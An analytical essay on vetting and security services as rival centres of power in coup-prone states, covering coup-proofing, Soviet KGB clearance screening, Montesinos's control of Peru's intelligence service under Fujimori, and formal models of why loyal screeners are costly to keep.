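# Vetting services as rival centres of power in coup-prone states

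## What vetting bodies are and why rulers who fear coups create them

Vetting, or screening, means investigating people and judging whether they may hold or keep a sensitive post. Nearly every state vets some people, such as officials who handle secrets, officers who command troops, or guards who stand close to the head of government. A vetting body, or screener, is an organisation that does this work. It may be a security service, a ruling party's personnel department, or a military counterintelligence service, which looks for spies and disloyalty in the armed forces. Where coups are common, these bodies also tell the ruler which of his people might try to remove him.

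### Coups, self-coups and coup-proofing

A coup is a seizure of state power by a small group inside the state apparatus. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) takes its account of the mechanism from Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups. The plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest of the state. They don't have to beat the whole army or win over the public if they move fast and everyone else soon accepts the result.

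Counting coups requires a stricter rule. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who maintain a worldwide list, include illegal and overt attempts by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive, and they call an attempt successful if the perpetrators or their agents hold power for at least seven days. The word "overt" excludes plots that never became attempts, which the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* includes. Its list runs from 1945 to early 2026 and has 1,161 events: 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. The conspiracies matter most for studying vetting, but they are probably the least reliable entries, since a government may have its own reasons for announcing a foiled plot.

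In a self-coup, a leader already in office seizes power that the law does not give him. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) distinguishes this rapid move from slower takeovers, in which an incumbent gathers power by small, quasi-legal steps, though he concedes that the two overlap. Goldsmith verified 147 self-coups that took place between 1950 and 2022, using eight existing datasets that often disagreed.

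Coup-proofing covers the measures a regime takes to prevent a coup. Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria went about it and found five elements in common:

1. **Special loyalties.** The ruler fills the posts that matter most in a coup with relatives or members of his own tribe, sect or ethnic group, and applies looser standards elsewhere.
2. **A parallel military.** A second armed force, bound to the ruler and outside the defence ministry's chain of command, stands between the regular army and the capital.
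3. **Overlapping security agencies.** Several services with overlapping jurisdictions watch the armed forces and one another, and each has its own line to the leadership.
4. **Expertise in the regular army.** The regime trains its officers well in the technical side of their profession while it breaks up their sense of belonging to a body with interests of its own.
5. **Money.** The regime finds the funds for everything above.

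Quinlivan adapted the list from Donald Horowitz's work on preventing coups in ethnically divided states. The list describes how three durable regimes arranged their defences. It can't show how much each element contributed, because a similar regime that fell would not have been in the sample.

The parallel military and the overlapping agencies are both forms of counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up rival armed or security bodies so that each can detect or resist the others. Quinlivan makes a separate argument for the agencies, which begins with the danger of inaction. A ruler can usually survive if his army does nothing, but a security service can bring him down that way because he depends on it to find plots against him. He therefore needs his services to be diligent as well as loyal, and he cannot easily tell whether a quiet year means that there were no plots or that nobody looked.

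Giving several agencies the same job helps guard against one that misses a conspiracy or joins it, because a competitor may report the failure or betrayal. Quinlivan compares this arrangement to a market with many sellers of security and one demanding buyer. Separate lines to the leadership matter as much as the number of agencies, since a rival's warning is useless if it has to pass through the office of the man it accuses. The Iraqi regime learned the danger of relying on a single security chief in June 1973, when Nazim Kzar nearly carried off a coup despite poor organisation and little political support.

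Sayigh's *Agencies of Coercion* describes the same multiplication of intelligence agencies that watched one another across the Middle East and North Africa from the 1970s onward. The pattern was never universal; the communist states of Central and Eastern Europe relied mainly on what Thomson's *Watching the Watchers* calls unitary agencies, meaning one service per country that handled repression, espionage and counterespionage together. A fragmented apparatus instead has several services with overlapping functions. A single service can pool its information, which helps against mass unrest, but having several makes it harder for any one chief to hide something from the ruler.

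### Bodies that fight and bodies that screen

Presidential guards and party militias exist to fight. According to Quinlivan, a parallel military must be able to engage, and perhaps defeat, disloyal units near the places that matter to the regime, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. Sayigh's examples include Syria's Defense Companies, Yemen's Central Security Forces and Libya's Revolutionary Guards Corps under Qadhafi, all of which had heavy weapons.

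Screening bodies work with files, informers and interviews. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) observe in *Double-Edged Swords* that internal security services spend much of their effort on high-ranking and mid-level members of the regime itself. Military counterintelligence does this from within the units. Iraq's Military Security Service had about 5,000 people, which Quinlivan judged enough to put agents in every formation and at every echelon. A party personnel office does it through appointments. Saddam Hussein used Baath Party files that recorded each member's tribal ties to move men he trusted into key posts and men he doubted into minor ones.

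Secret police both gather intelligence and use force. *Guardians of the Regime* (Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues, 2025) defines them as internal security agencies that stand apart from the rest of the security apparatus and direct both violence and intelligence work against political opponents. The Cheka, the first Soviet secret police, could investigate, arrest, interrogate, try and execute people, as Thomson recounts. These were considerable coercive powers, but of the kind used on prisoners rather than in battle. Other bodies have combined intelligence work with military force more fully. Iraq's larger security agencies had uniformed troops with heavier weapons, and Syria's Defense Companies, a fighting force, ran an intelligence branch at various times.

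A coup requires both armed force and knowledge of which commanders would resist. A guard division has tanks but may lack that knowledge, while a counterintelligence service may have it but need to borrow tanks. A body with both needs fewer partners, which leaves fewer people who might reveal the plot.

### Why a ruler needs screeners

Successful coups account for 35% of authoritarian collapses since 1945, more than any other cause, according to a figure from Geddes, Wright and Frantz cited in Paine's *The Dictator's Powersharing Dilemma* (2019). The danger was greatest in the Cold War. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* notes that coups have since removed a smaller share of autocratic leaders, partly because military regimes, which usually change leaders by coup, have become much rarer. The threat comes disproportionately from people the ruler has brought into government.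 Using data on African ethnic groups since 1945, Paine calculates that groups with cabinet-level positions were 2.2 times as likely as excluded groups to carry out a successful coup.

A ruler who tries to do without screeners by appointing only people he already trusts quickly runs out of them. Quinlivan puts the Saudi royal family at about 0.2% of the country's population, and Saddam Hussein's tribe at about 0.1% of Iraq's. A community with Iraq's age structure needs more than 70,000 members to supply 10,000 men aged 20 to 39 for the lower ranks of a single division, even if every man that age serves. When Saddam's regime expanded its Republican Guard from one brigade to twenty-eight during the war with Iran, it had to recruit well beyond the inner circle and find other ways of screening the newcomers.

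A ruler cannot easily tell whether officers he doesn't know are loyal. An officer whose promotion depends on loyalty will profess it whether he feels it or not, and one who is plotting has the most reason to be convincing. The ruler therefore learns little from oaths, party cards and applause. He needs someone to find out what the officer is like when he isn't trying to appear loyal, by looking into his friends, debts, relatives and what he says at dinner.

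Disloyal officers are harder to identify because plots are small. Suppose an army has 10,000 officers, 20 of whom are plotting, and a screener judges each officer correctly 95% of the time (a generous assumption). The screener would catch 19 of the plotters but also accuse about 500 loyal officers, and the test offers no way to tell the two groups apart. Paine also notes that insider coups can go undetected and succeed within a few hours. A ruler who waits for troops to move will therefore probably act too late.

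Counterbalancing makes plots easier for screeners to detect, and Quinlivan's account of how it does so also explains why a nervous regime would want competent officers. A well-trained officer who sees a parallel military near the palace assumes that he may have to defeat it, so he wants more units on his side and must approach more commanders. Five conspirators form 10 pairs who might exchange a message, and twenty form 190. Each added contact gives an informer another chance to hear of the plan. Trained officers also increase the risk of exposure because they like detailed plans, which have to be passed around.

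### The guardianship dilemma

Guards who can protect a ruler can also remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma and usually apply to armies. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) challenge this logic in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, arguing that an army facing a powerful enemy has reason to stay loyal because after a coup it would have to defeat that enemy itself. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that soldiers can also be disloyal by declining to defend the ruler against an uprising, and that a competent army has less reason to save him because it can expect to survive a change of regime. A later section covers the formal models behind these claims.

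A vetting body could let a ruler keep strong guards by identifying the disloyal ones, but it is also a guard that could betray him. Its power comes from what it knows and from the ruler's reliance on its judgement, and a vetting body that knows enough to find a conspiracy also knows enough to organise or ignore one. Thomson calls the bargain between autocrats and their secret police a "Faustian pact". The ruler created the vetting body because he could not judge loyalty himself, and he is no better at judging its loyalty, so in one respect his new problem is worse than the original.

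### When rulers found secret police

Mehrl and colleagues report that secret police existed in fewer than a third of non-democracies from 1950 to 2018, which is surprising if they are so useful and coups so common. To find out when rulers create secret police, the researchers assembled 3,759 yearly observations of 120 autocracies from 1951 to 2018. In these data, rulers created secret police 31 times in 29 countries, including twice each in Iran and Cuba.

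Mehrl and colleagues began with more than forty candidate predictors from earlier research, each measured a year before the outcome, and used a statistical procedure called the LASSO to choose among them. The LASSO fits a regression with a penalty of λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + …), the sum of the absolute sizes of all the coefficients multiplied by a number λ that sets the strength of the penalty. A variable that improves the prediction too little to offset its penalty gets a coefficient of exactly zero and drops out. Because formations are rare, they divided the data used to set λ into parts with about the same number of formations in each. They then checked the result with a different selection method, which produced a similar list.

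Autocracies were more likely to create secret police where protest was more intense, where civil society groups opposed to the whole political system were stronger, and where the country had international rivals. They were also more likely to do so when they had the means, through greater wealth, larger military budgets or a ruler who had already concentrated power. Long-established regimes and those that already repressed civil society heavily were less likely to create them.

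Successful coups in neighbouring countries were selected as a predictor of secret police formation, but a recent coup attempt at home and the time since the last one were not, which fits poorly with the usual explanation. Mehrl and colleagues suggest that rulers create secret police to keep threats from forming, and avoid doing so once a threat is acute, when a new coercive agency might weaken them further against their own elite. They also conclude that these agencies mainly target people outside the regime. When they applied the same predictors to counterweight paramilitaries, protest, wealth and military spending made formation less likely rather than more, which suggests that rulers create paramilitaries and secret police under different conditions.

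Thirty-one events are too few to support strong conclusions. The estimate for neighbouring coups is only about one and a half times its standard error, and standard errors calculated after a selection step on the same data tend to be too small. A variable that the LASSO drops may still have an effect that the data are too sparse to detect. The definition of secret police is a more important limitation. It excludes agencies that report to the military, and therefore much of military counterintelligence, which a ruler worried about his own officers would presumably turn to first for screening. The study is good evidence that fear of coups does not by itself explain secret police, but it leaves the question open for vetting bodies in general.

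A ruler can use an agency for purposes other than the one it was founded for. A service built to watch protesters has informers, files and powers of arrest, which he can also use against his generals.

### Two dangers

A screener may act against the ruler, as Kzar did. It may join a coup, lead one, or keep quiet about one, and it can prepare for a coup by clearing its friends and reporting its rivals.

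A vetting service may also help the ruler act against the constitution. Geddes and colleagues argue that a dictator with full control of internal security gains an advantage over the rest of the elite in information and the capacity for violence, which makes it harder for them to oust or restrain him. An elected president could use a compliant vetting service the same way, by removing in advance the officers who would refuse an unlawful order. Self-coups seem to succeed more often than ordinary coups. Their success rate is around 80%, according to an Asia Times article by political scientists on South Korea's failed martial law of December 2024, while the Cline Center's totals imply a little over half for realized and attempted coups together. The comparison is rough because the lists use different definitions.

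A ruler who fears his vetting service will want it to answer to him alone, through a chief he picked, without reporting to the ministry or parliament. This makes it harder for the service to conspire without him, but it also removes the people who might have stopped the two from conspiring together.

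## How the power to screen others becomes political power

In most states, a ruler, a minister or a promotion board makes appointments, and the vetting service only advises them. The service gains influence by preparing the material they read, and following a single promotion shows how much.

### One promotion, from nomination to decision

Suppose an army puts forward three colonels to command a brigade near the capital, and the vetting service favours one of them. The case is invented, but several of its steps have counterparts in the Soviet security clearance system, which Lezina (2020) reconstructed in *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy*, largely from the orders of the KGB, the Soviet security service from 1954.

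The service can influence the list of nominees before it is drawn up. If one of its officers mentions to the general in charge that a certain colonel might run into difficulties, the general will probably not nominate him. The remark leaves no record, and often it is not needed. Saulius Grybkauskas, a historian of Soviet Lithuania whose work Lezina draws on, found that the clearance system deterred some employees from seeking promotion at all.

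Once the names arrive, the service opens or retrieves a file on each colonel. The rules usually set a minimum search. For the two higher levels of Soviet clearance, the KGB checked security and police records for the previous five years at the candidate's places of work and residence. It looked further if he had relatives or acquaintances in capitalist countries or if his biography seemed suspicious, and frequent changes of job or address were enough to raise suspicion. A vetting officer can therefore stop at the minimum for his favourite and keep searching a rival's past until he finds something damaging. He can also delay the rival's file. If the army must fill the command by a set date, the delay has the same effect as a refusal but looks like overwork.

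Informers' reports are the easiest part of a vetting file to distort, because few people may know who supplied them. The officer who runs the informers decides whom to ask and what to ask them. An informer who depends on him for money or protection will usually sense which answer he wants. The officer can also invent a report and credit it to a source whose name he must protect. In 1962 the KGB's chairman, Vladimir Semichastny, ordered the officers who ran agents at industrial and transport sites to also handle clearances for top-secret work there. This probably saved effort, but the same officer now gathered the evidence and judged it. The KGB later gave the clearance work to special groups.

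The service then reduces the file to a page or two. If the rival's file contains forty reports, three of them hostile, an assessment that quotes only those three contains no false statement. The favourite's assessment can leave out his debts. The reader would notice these omissions only if he asked for both files and read them himself, which is the work he set up the service to avoid.

The service sends its assessment to the promotion board or, for a post this close to the palace, to the ruler. By then it may have traded favours with board members. A member whose son-in-law is waiting for clearance has a reason to back the service's colonel, and neither side has to mention the exchange. The service can also say in person what it would not put in writing.

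A vetting service's wrongful refusals are hard to discover, because a loyal colonel it rejects never gets to prove his loyalty in command of the brigade. If the service clears a plotter, by contrast, a coup attempt may reveal the mistake. Even honest screeners therefore have good reason to reject doubtful candidates, so a dishonest one can pass off favouritism as caution.

A captured vetting body passes its own allies and rejects others regardless of the evidence, but it doesn't have to reject many people. Suppose there are 1,000 promotions in a year, with three candidates for each post, and ten of the posts would matter in a coup. If the service has one ally among the candidates for each of those ten, it has to reject the other two, which comes to 20 of the 3,000 candidates, or 0.7%. It can judge the candidates for the other 990 posts honestly. A ruler who watched only the overall refusal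 rate would see nothing odd.

### Six sources of power

The veto over careers also affects people whom the service never refuses. An officer who hopes for promotion will have to pass another check, so he has reason not to quarrel with the people who will carry it out. The veto can also affect the people meant to supervise the service. Computer Weekly's *Surveillance expert ‘unfairly’ refused job at intelligence regulator after MI5 intervened* describes a British example. Eric Kind, a specialist in surveillance law, was due to become the first head of investigations at the watchdog that oversees the intelligence services. The Home Office refused him clearance after MI5, the domestic security service, objected to his past links with privacy campaigners and called him "insufficiently deferential".

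A vetting service can also use its files to control the people it screens. For this purpose, a compromised officer is more useful in a senior post than out of one, because he has something to lose that the service can take away. The service loses this leverage once the ruler, or whoever else would punish the officer, learns what is in the file.

A vetting service with private access to the ruler can describe a general to him when the general isn't there to respond. If the general has no such access himself, he may have to ask the service to speak for him, so that it both judges and represents him.

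A service with the right to arrest and interrogate can produce evidence as well as find it. A frightened prisoner names other people, which gives the service grounds to open a file on each of them. Thomson recounts how the NKVD, Stalin's secret police in the 1930s, staged show trials of leading figures from the Politburo and the military. An ordinary promotion check could not have removed men of that rank.

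The service gains influence over units it doesn't command by placing protégés in them. An officer who knows who helped him get his post will listen to that person. But protégés and the service's own staff have ambitions too. Thomson describes how Lavrentii Beria, deputy to the NKVD chief Nikolai Yezhov, undermined Yezhov from inside the agency and then replaced him.

A vetting service's knowledge of who is discontented warns the ruler of threats, but it could also help a plotter find recruits. A later section discusses a list of generals compiled inside South Korea's military counterintelligence command. A conspiracy is most at risk when a plotter approaches someone new, who may report it. Suppose a plotter needs five commanders, and each one he picks without inside knowledge has a one-in-five chance of reporting him. His chance of getting through all five conversations unreported is 0.8⁵,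 or about 33%. If files let him choose men with a one-in-twenty chance of reporting him, it rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A counterintelligence officer has a further advantage, because he can tell an outraged commander that the approach was a loyalty test.

### Clearance for secret work in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union applied this kind of screening to a large part of its workforce. So much information was secret that dairies and sewing factories had offices for classified papers, known from 1965 as First departments. Anyone who needed to see these papers had to have a clearance, and by the mid-1980s the KGB did up to 2.5 million checks a year, according to a KGB newsletter that Lezina cites.

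The personnel office of a factory or institute started the process and passed the candidate's questionnaire, autobiography and list of relatives to the First department, which applied to the KGB. The First department was formally part of the enterprise, but the KGB had a say in appointing and dismissing the department's head. The KGB also had to agree to the enterprise's list of posts that required the higher clearances.

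When the KGB refused someone clearance, the rules forbade anyone to tell the candidate, so his managers had to give another reason for not hiring him. Lezina finds this ban in the secrecy instructions of 1959, 1965, 1972 and 1987. The 1972 instruction was the first to list formal grounds for refusal, such as a conviction for serious state crimes or relatives abroad with whom the candidate kept in touch. But the list began with people whose access the security service considered "undesirable", a ground that required no evidence. Employees could also lose a clearance they already had. Managers at the most sensitive plants then tended to look for a pretext to dismiss them, because Soviet labour law provided no official ground. The interviews and memoirs Lezina uses suggest that most employees knew about the KGB's role anyway, but they could not contest its decisions because officially there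 had been none.

*Secrecy and State Capacity* (Mark Harrison, 2017) uses archives from Soviet Lithuania to examine what the KGB based its judgements on. The picture elsewhere may have been different. In 1979 about 14,000 people there, some 1% of public employees, were cleared for the highest level of secrecy. The KGB turned down around 7% of candidates in both 1973 and 1981. Harrison points out that this rate understates the effect of vetting, since managers would not have put forward anyone who was sure to fail.

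In December 1972 the KGB in the city of Panevėžys reported to its headquarters in Vilnius on people about whom it held compromising evidence. It had 128 items against the 79 of them who held senior positions. Only three items concerned suspicious behaviour in the present, which would have included going to church or meeting foreigners without permission. Nearly all the rest concerned the person's birth or childhood, what relatives had done, or the person's own actions at least twenty years earlier, during the war or the armed resistance that followed it.

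Harrison concludes that the KGB had no real knowledge of people's inner loyalties and relied on indirect signals, which must have held back many loyal citizens and let through disloyal ones with clean family records. Although the file was a poor test of loyalty, it gave the KGB a lasting hold over people, because an engineer could stop going to church but could do nothing about an uncle who had fled abroad in 1944. Grybkauskas observes that people who received clearance despite incriminating data could be blackmailed. By Lezina's figures, they made up about 600 of the 12,000 people in Lithuania who held the two higher clearances in the late 1980s. How often the KGB used such threats is unknown.

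The screening may have done little to protect secrets. In 1988 the KGB's reviewers found that more than 70% of specialists with the two higher clearances never came into contact with secret information. Lezina argues that the system survived because it made people depend on the authorities for their careers, and that it also raised the KGB's standing in the state. A 1987 resolution made the KGB's interpretations of the secrecy rules binding on every ministry.

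The KGB did not simply grab this power, however. From the late 1950s its leaders repeatedly called for fewer checks, while Harrison finds that factory managers kept asking for more clearances because secret work brought better supplies. The Hoover Institution (2023) summarises the argument of Harrison's later book, *Secret Leviathan* (2023), as a trade in which Soviet leaders accepted a less capable state in exchange for their own survival.

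### Montesinos and the SIN

The KGB screened millions of people through an established procedure, but in Peru one man took over the promotion of senior officers within a few months, without holding any post that entitled him to do so. He was Vladimiro Montesinos, a former army captain and lawyer who advised Alberto Fujimori, president from 1990 to 2000. The fullest account of his position is *El Servicio de Inteligencia Nacional*, a chapter of the judgment by Peru's Supreme Court (Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República) in the criminal case against Fujimori. Much of the evidence is testimony from officers and officials who had worked with Montesinos. Some had reason to exaggerate his power to excuse their own obedience, but they largely agree on how it worked.

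Montesinos began in 1989 as an informant for the SIN, the national intelligence service, and brought it files from the public prosecutor's office. During the 1990 election campaign he got an accusation of tax fraud against Fujimori dropped, and Fujimori came to trust him. After the election Fujimori wanted to make him head of the SIN, but the prime minister objected, so Montesinos became an adviser to its leadership, at first informally. In January 1991 General Julio Salazar Monroe became head of the service, with Montesinos's support. According to a SIN political adviser, Salazar opened the meetings but Montesinos ran them, and the service's directors reported to Montesinos.

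Colonel Víctor Silva Mendoza testified that when he visited Montesinos in late November 1990, Montesinos offered him command of the army's intelligence service for the following year. Silva got the post. A year later Montesinos telephoned to tell him that he would become deputy director of the army's intelligence directorate, and he did. The Supreme Court concluded that Montesinos also obtained the appointments of top army and police commanders, including General Nicolás Hermoza Ríos, who became commander of the army. General Rodolfo Robles called the result a "parallel loyalty", in which officers in the intelligence bodies answered to Montesinos rather than to the army or its commander.

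Montesinos could do this because he controlled access to President Fujimori. Hermoza testified that Fujimori introduced Montesinos as his representative at the defence ministry, after which the ministry's resolutions went to the SIN first. The court found that senior officers lost direct access to Fujimori and had to go through Montesinos. Officers could not easily tell whether an order came from Fujimori or Montesinos, and they had to go through Montesinos to ask.

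Laws then formalised much of the arrangement. A decree of November 1991, drafted in the SIN under Montesinos's guidelines, put the service in charge of all state intelligence work. The head of the SIN would propose the heads of the other intelligence bodies, the SIN's budget would be secret, and anyone who refused it information could face criminal charges. A companion decree let the president appoint the military commanders directly and keep them for as long as he liked. Congress repealed the intelligence decree in December. In April 1992 Fujimori carried out a self-coup, and in July his government restored the decree with some changes. By then Hermoza already headed the joint command of the armed forces. The self-coup thus gave the SIN back its legal powers, and Fujimori could count on commanders whom Montesinos had helped to choose.

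Later that year some officers tried to overthrow Fujimori and failed. A US military intelligence document from December 1992, published by the National Security Archive, describes the army as full of rumours that interrogators had tortured the plotters, and mentions a report that Montesinos had supervised the sessions. This evidence is second-hand, but officers who believed these accounts would have had another reason to keep their complaints to themselves.

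Money made him still more independent of the ministries. Salazar testified that, on Fujimori's orders, Montesinos received two reserve funds from the SIN's budget and accounted for them only to the president. *U.S. Shrugged Off Corruption, Abuse in Service of Drug War*, an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that the CIA also directed at least $10 million in cash to an anti-drug unit that he had founded inside the SIN and personally controlled.

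The SIN's hold on the armed forces eventually took written form. An anthropologist who had worked on Peru's truth commission report told the court that all the officers finally signed an "act of subjection" in 2000. Sigüeñas Alvarado and Lino Paliza (2023), in *Limits to the Fundamental Rights of the Military in Peru*, date what appears to be the same document to 13 March 1999 and treat it as part of a forced subordination of the armed forces.

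The SIN's political adviser divided the relationship between Fujimori and Montesinos into three phases. Montesinos took orders from Fujimori in the early years, then the two shared decisions, and in the final year Montesinos began to make some without consulting the president. A report by Peru's Congreso de la República stresses that Montesinos did not act autonomously, based on the 1992 law that subordinated the intelligence system to the president. The two accounts may not conflict, since a president can remain legally in charge after he has stopped hearing about some decisions.

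### What a screener cannot do alone

A veto works only if somebody enforces it. In Lithuania, clearance sometimes took so long that managers appointed people before the answer came. If the KGB later objected, the managers stalled and bargained, and Harrison notes that this could succeed if the KGB officer responsible changed jobs before enforcing his deadline. The Panevėžys report included ten people who still held posts for which the KGB had refused them. Harrison attributes such leniency to a shortage of people whose reliability was assured.

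The 1987 rules exempted senior party officials, including the secretaries of party committees, from KGB screening, so the people with authority over the service did not depend on its approval. The government could also withdraw the KGB's screening powers. In 1988 it largely ended KGB approval for the lowest level of clearance, which removed about a million checks a year.

A ruler can disregard what a screener tells him, and Montesinos owed his career to a ruler who did. In July 1990 the army's intelligence service wrote a note on his record, and Fujimori's first vice-president testified that he handed it to Fujimori in person. Fujimori said at his trial that he had heard about criticisms of Montesinos, but that the man inspired confidence in him. The head of the army service lost his post on the day Fujimori took office because, according to the journalist Gustavo Gorriti, he had circulated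 information about Montesinos's past. The vetting body had done its job but, unlike Montesinos, it had no private access to the new president.

Montesinos depended on Fujimori in much the same way. He had no rank, and the SIN had to borrow soldiers from the armed forces for its special operations. Between 800 and 900 uniformed police guarded it. When his position collapsed in September 2000, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported accounts that he had taken refuge in the security headquarters with military allies and a personal force said to number in the hundreds. Although he had chosen commanders for ten years, he was supposedly negotiating with the government and the military command to avoid retribution.

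A vetting chief keeps his private line to the ruler and his power of arrest only as long as the ruler allows, and his veto needs both the ruler's backing and other people's obedience. His protégés are a little more durable, because they keep their own commands after he falls, but their loyalty may weaken when he can no longer promote them. His files and his knowledge of who is discontented last longest. After his dismissal he may keep copies of the files, and he will remember what was in them. He can still threaten people with exposure if somebody else would act on it, though the threat is weaker once the ruler has stopped listening to him. He needs nobody's permission to use his knowledge of which commanders are unhappy.

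Leaving information out also works on a ruler who distrusts the vetting service. Fujimori was given a note about Montesinos and ignored it, but a ruler cannot weigh a warning he never receives. The risk is probably greatest where one service does all the screening, because the ruler has no other files to check against.

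## Why a loyal screener is hard to buy: the formal models

A ruler who can't tell whether his vetting chief is loyal can still try to make loyalty pay better than betrayal. An invented example gives an idea of the price. Suppose the chief receives pay worth w if he stays loyal. If he tries to seize power, he succeeds with probability q and gains something worth V to him, and if he fails he suffers a loss of L. Either way he gives up his pay. If he cares only about his average gain, he stays loyal as long as

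w ≥ qV − (1 − q)L

Suppose a screener gains V = 100 if a coup succeeds and loses L = 50 if it fails, and the chance of success is q. He needs no pay to stay loyal while q is 1/3 or less, because his expected loss is at least as large as his expected gain. He needs 10 at q = 0.4 and 40 at q = 0.6. Better files raise q, since they tell him which commanders are discontented and which would resist. A service that gets better at screening therefore becomes more expensive to keep loyal.

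A ruler can also raise L. If the chief would lose 150 instead of 50 from failure, the required pay at q = 0.6 falls from 40 to nothing. But this works only if the ruler spares loyal men. Suppose there is a 20% chance that he will arrest the chief on a false suspicion, in which case the chief would lose his pay and the same 150. Loyalty is then worth 0.8w − 30, and the required pay rises to 37.5, close to the original 40. McMahon and Slantchev summarise a related argument that Philip Roessler made about sub-Saharan Africa in 2011. Rulers who take precautions against suspected members of the elite make them more anxious, and so more prone to violence.

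The chief must also believe that the ruler will keep paying. In Timothy Besley and James Robinson's (2010) model, a ruler who cannot commit to a wage high enough to keep the army loyal does best to keep the army smaller than it should be.

In the example, everyone knows the value of q. The formal models also cover how a ruler should choose his agent, what the agent knows that the ruler doesn't, and what the agent can do besides staging a coup.

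### Why a dictator might want a less able vizier

In 2011 the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published *Dictators and Their Viziers*, which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a ruler threatened by an enemy chooses how competent a vizier, or chief subordinate, to hire and what to pay him. The vizier then learns something about the enemy that the ruler does not know, and decides whether to serve the ruler or betray him.

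In McMahon and Slantchev's summary, a competent vizier is more likely to discover whether the enemy is weak, which gives him more reason to betray the ruler by doing nothing about the threat. The ruler therefore hires someone less able, who is more likely to stay loyal and will accept lower pay. He doesn't hire a complete fool, because a vizier who could not tell a weak enemy from a strong one would waste resources.

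A variant of the opening example shows why the ruler must pay more to a chief with this kind of knowledge, even when it makes him no stronger. Suppose a coup would succeed with probability 0.6 in half of all months and 0.1 in the other half, and the ruler cannot tell them apart. If the chief can't either, he sees an average chance of 0.35 and stays loyal for pay of 2.5. A chief who always knows which kind of month it is will wait for one when the chance is 0.6, so the ruler has to pay him 40 every month to prevent a coup. A chief who judges correctly 80% of the time needs 25.

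McMahon and Slantchev object that the vizier's competence in this model is unrelated to his ability to defeat the enemy. If a dull vizier also made the ruler more likely to lose, saving on his pay would be much less attractive. The objection is strong for generals, whose job is to win, but weaker for a vetting chief, who mostly judges threats. Even so, a chief who misses conspiracies saves the ruler money only until one succeeds, so the model probably describes a ruler's temptation better than it describes good policy. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the model's two authors called it a "toy model", a kind that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts.

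### Politics and corruption

Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, model the agencies whose routine work is to stop opponents from organising. They distinguish two forms of moral hazard, the problem that arises when someone acting on another's behalf can serve himself instead. In "politics", the security agent uses his influence to take a larger share of the ruler's rents, meaning the benefits of holding power. In "corruption", he enriches himself without affecting those rents.

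The players are a ruler and one security agent, and the regime's resources total 1. The ruler moves first, choosing how much to spend on protection, B, and what share, s, of the remaining rents to give the agent. The agent then spends p on protecting the ruler and diverts the rest of the budget, B − p, to politics or corruption. The regime survives with probability p, and if it falls, both players get nothing.

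If politics is the only temptation, each unit the agent diverts adds to his share of the rents. His expected payoff is p(s + B − p)(1 − B), the probability of survival times his enlarged share of what the regime has left after paying for protection. His best choice is p = (B + s)/2, so he spends the whole budget on protection only if s is at least as large as B. A ruler who wants a bigger security budget must therefore hand over a bigger share of the rents. The ruler's best choice is to set both at one third, which gives the regime a one-in-three chance of survival. If the agent would work for nothing and divert nothing, the ruler would, under the same formulas, spend half his resources on protection and survive with probability one half.

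If the agent can also steal from the budget and keep a fraction γ of what he takes, he stays honest only if s(1 − B) ≥ γB. The gain from politics shrinks as the ruler spends more on protection, because fewer rents are left to capture, but the gain from stealing a unit of the budget does not. If γ is 1 and the ruler keeps protection at one third, the ruler has to give the agent half of the rents instead of a third. The ruler does better by cutting protection to a quarter.

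These are the equilibrium values, from the formulas in Dragu and Przeworski's *Appendix for "Preventive Repression"*:

| What the agent can divert the budget to | Spending on protection, which equals the chance of survival | Agent's share of the rents | Ruler's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics only | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.148 | 0.074 |
| Politics or corruption, γ up to 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.148 | 0.074 |
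| Politics or corruption, γ = 0.8 | 0.278 | 0.308 | 0.139 | 0.062 |
| Politics or corruption, γ = 1 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

Corruption changes nothing while γ is low, because the agent then gains more from politics than from stealing. Once stealing becomes easy enough, both players do worse. The agent loses because he cannot credibly promise not to steal, so the ruler gives him less money.

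In every row the agent diverts nothing, because the ruler knows γ and sets the budget and the share so that diversion doesn't pay. The losses come entirely from having to prevent diversion. A real ruler won't know how much his security chief could steal, and may never see the accounts. Montesinos, who had a private line to Peru's president and his own reserve funds, had both options.

The model also assumes that the agent can take a larger share from the ruler but can't replace him, and that he loses everything if the regime falls. He therefore always has some reason to protect the regime, which a chief who could take power himself might not.

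### When an outside enemy keeps the guards loyal

McMahon and Slantchev's model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses the general's social group, competence θ (theta) and military resources m. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup. Afterwards a threat of size T arrives from outside the government, either foreign or domestic, and whoever holds power must face it, including a general who has just taken over.

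The general's strength is competence multiplied by resources, S = θm. A coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1), where 1 stands for the ruler's own defences, and the threat is beaten with probability S/(S + T). Holding power is worth 1. A general who stays loyal gets b, the benefit that his social group draws from the existing order, provided he defeats the threat. A coup costs him c whether or not it succeeds. He therefore stays loyal if, and only if,

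T ≥ (S/c) × [S/(S + 1) − (b + c)]

McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with b = 0.25, c = 0.30, θ = 16, a small threat of 1 and a large threat of 4. With these numbers, the best strength for meeting the large threat is 4. A general of that strength would win a coup 80% of the time, but would then have an even chance against the outside enemy. His average payoff from a coup would be 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.1, while loyalty would give him 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so he stays loyal. If the threat were only 1, the same general would expect 0.34 from a coup and 0.20 from loyalty, so he would attempt the coup.

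A ruler who knows that the threat is small can prevent this by giving the general less strength. The best strength against a threat of 1 would be 3, but anything above about 2.2 would provoke a coup, so the ruler stops at that level and accepts a somewhat weaker defence. When both sides know the size of the threat, no coups occur in the model.

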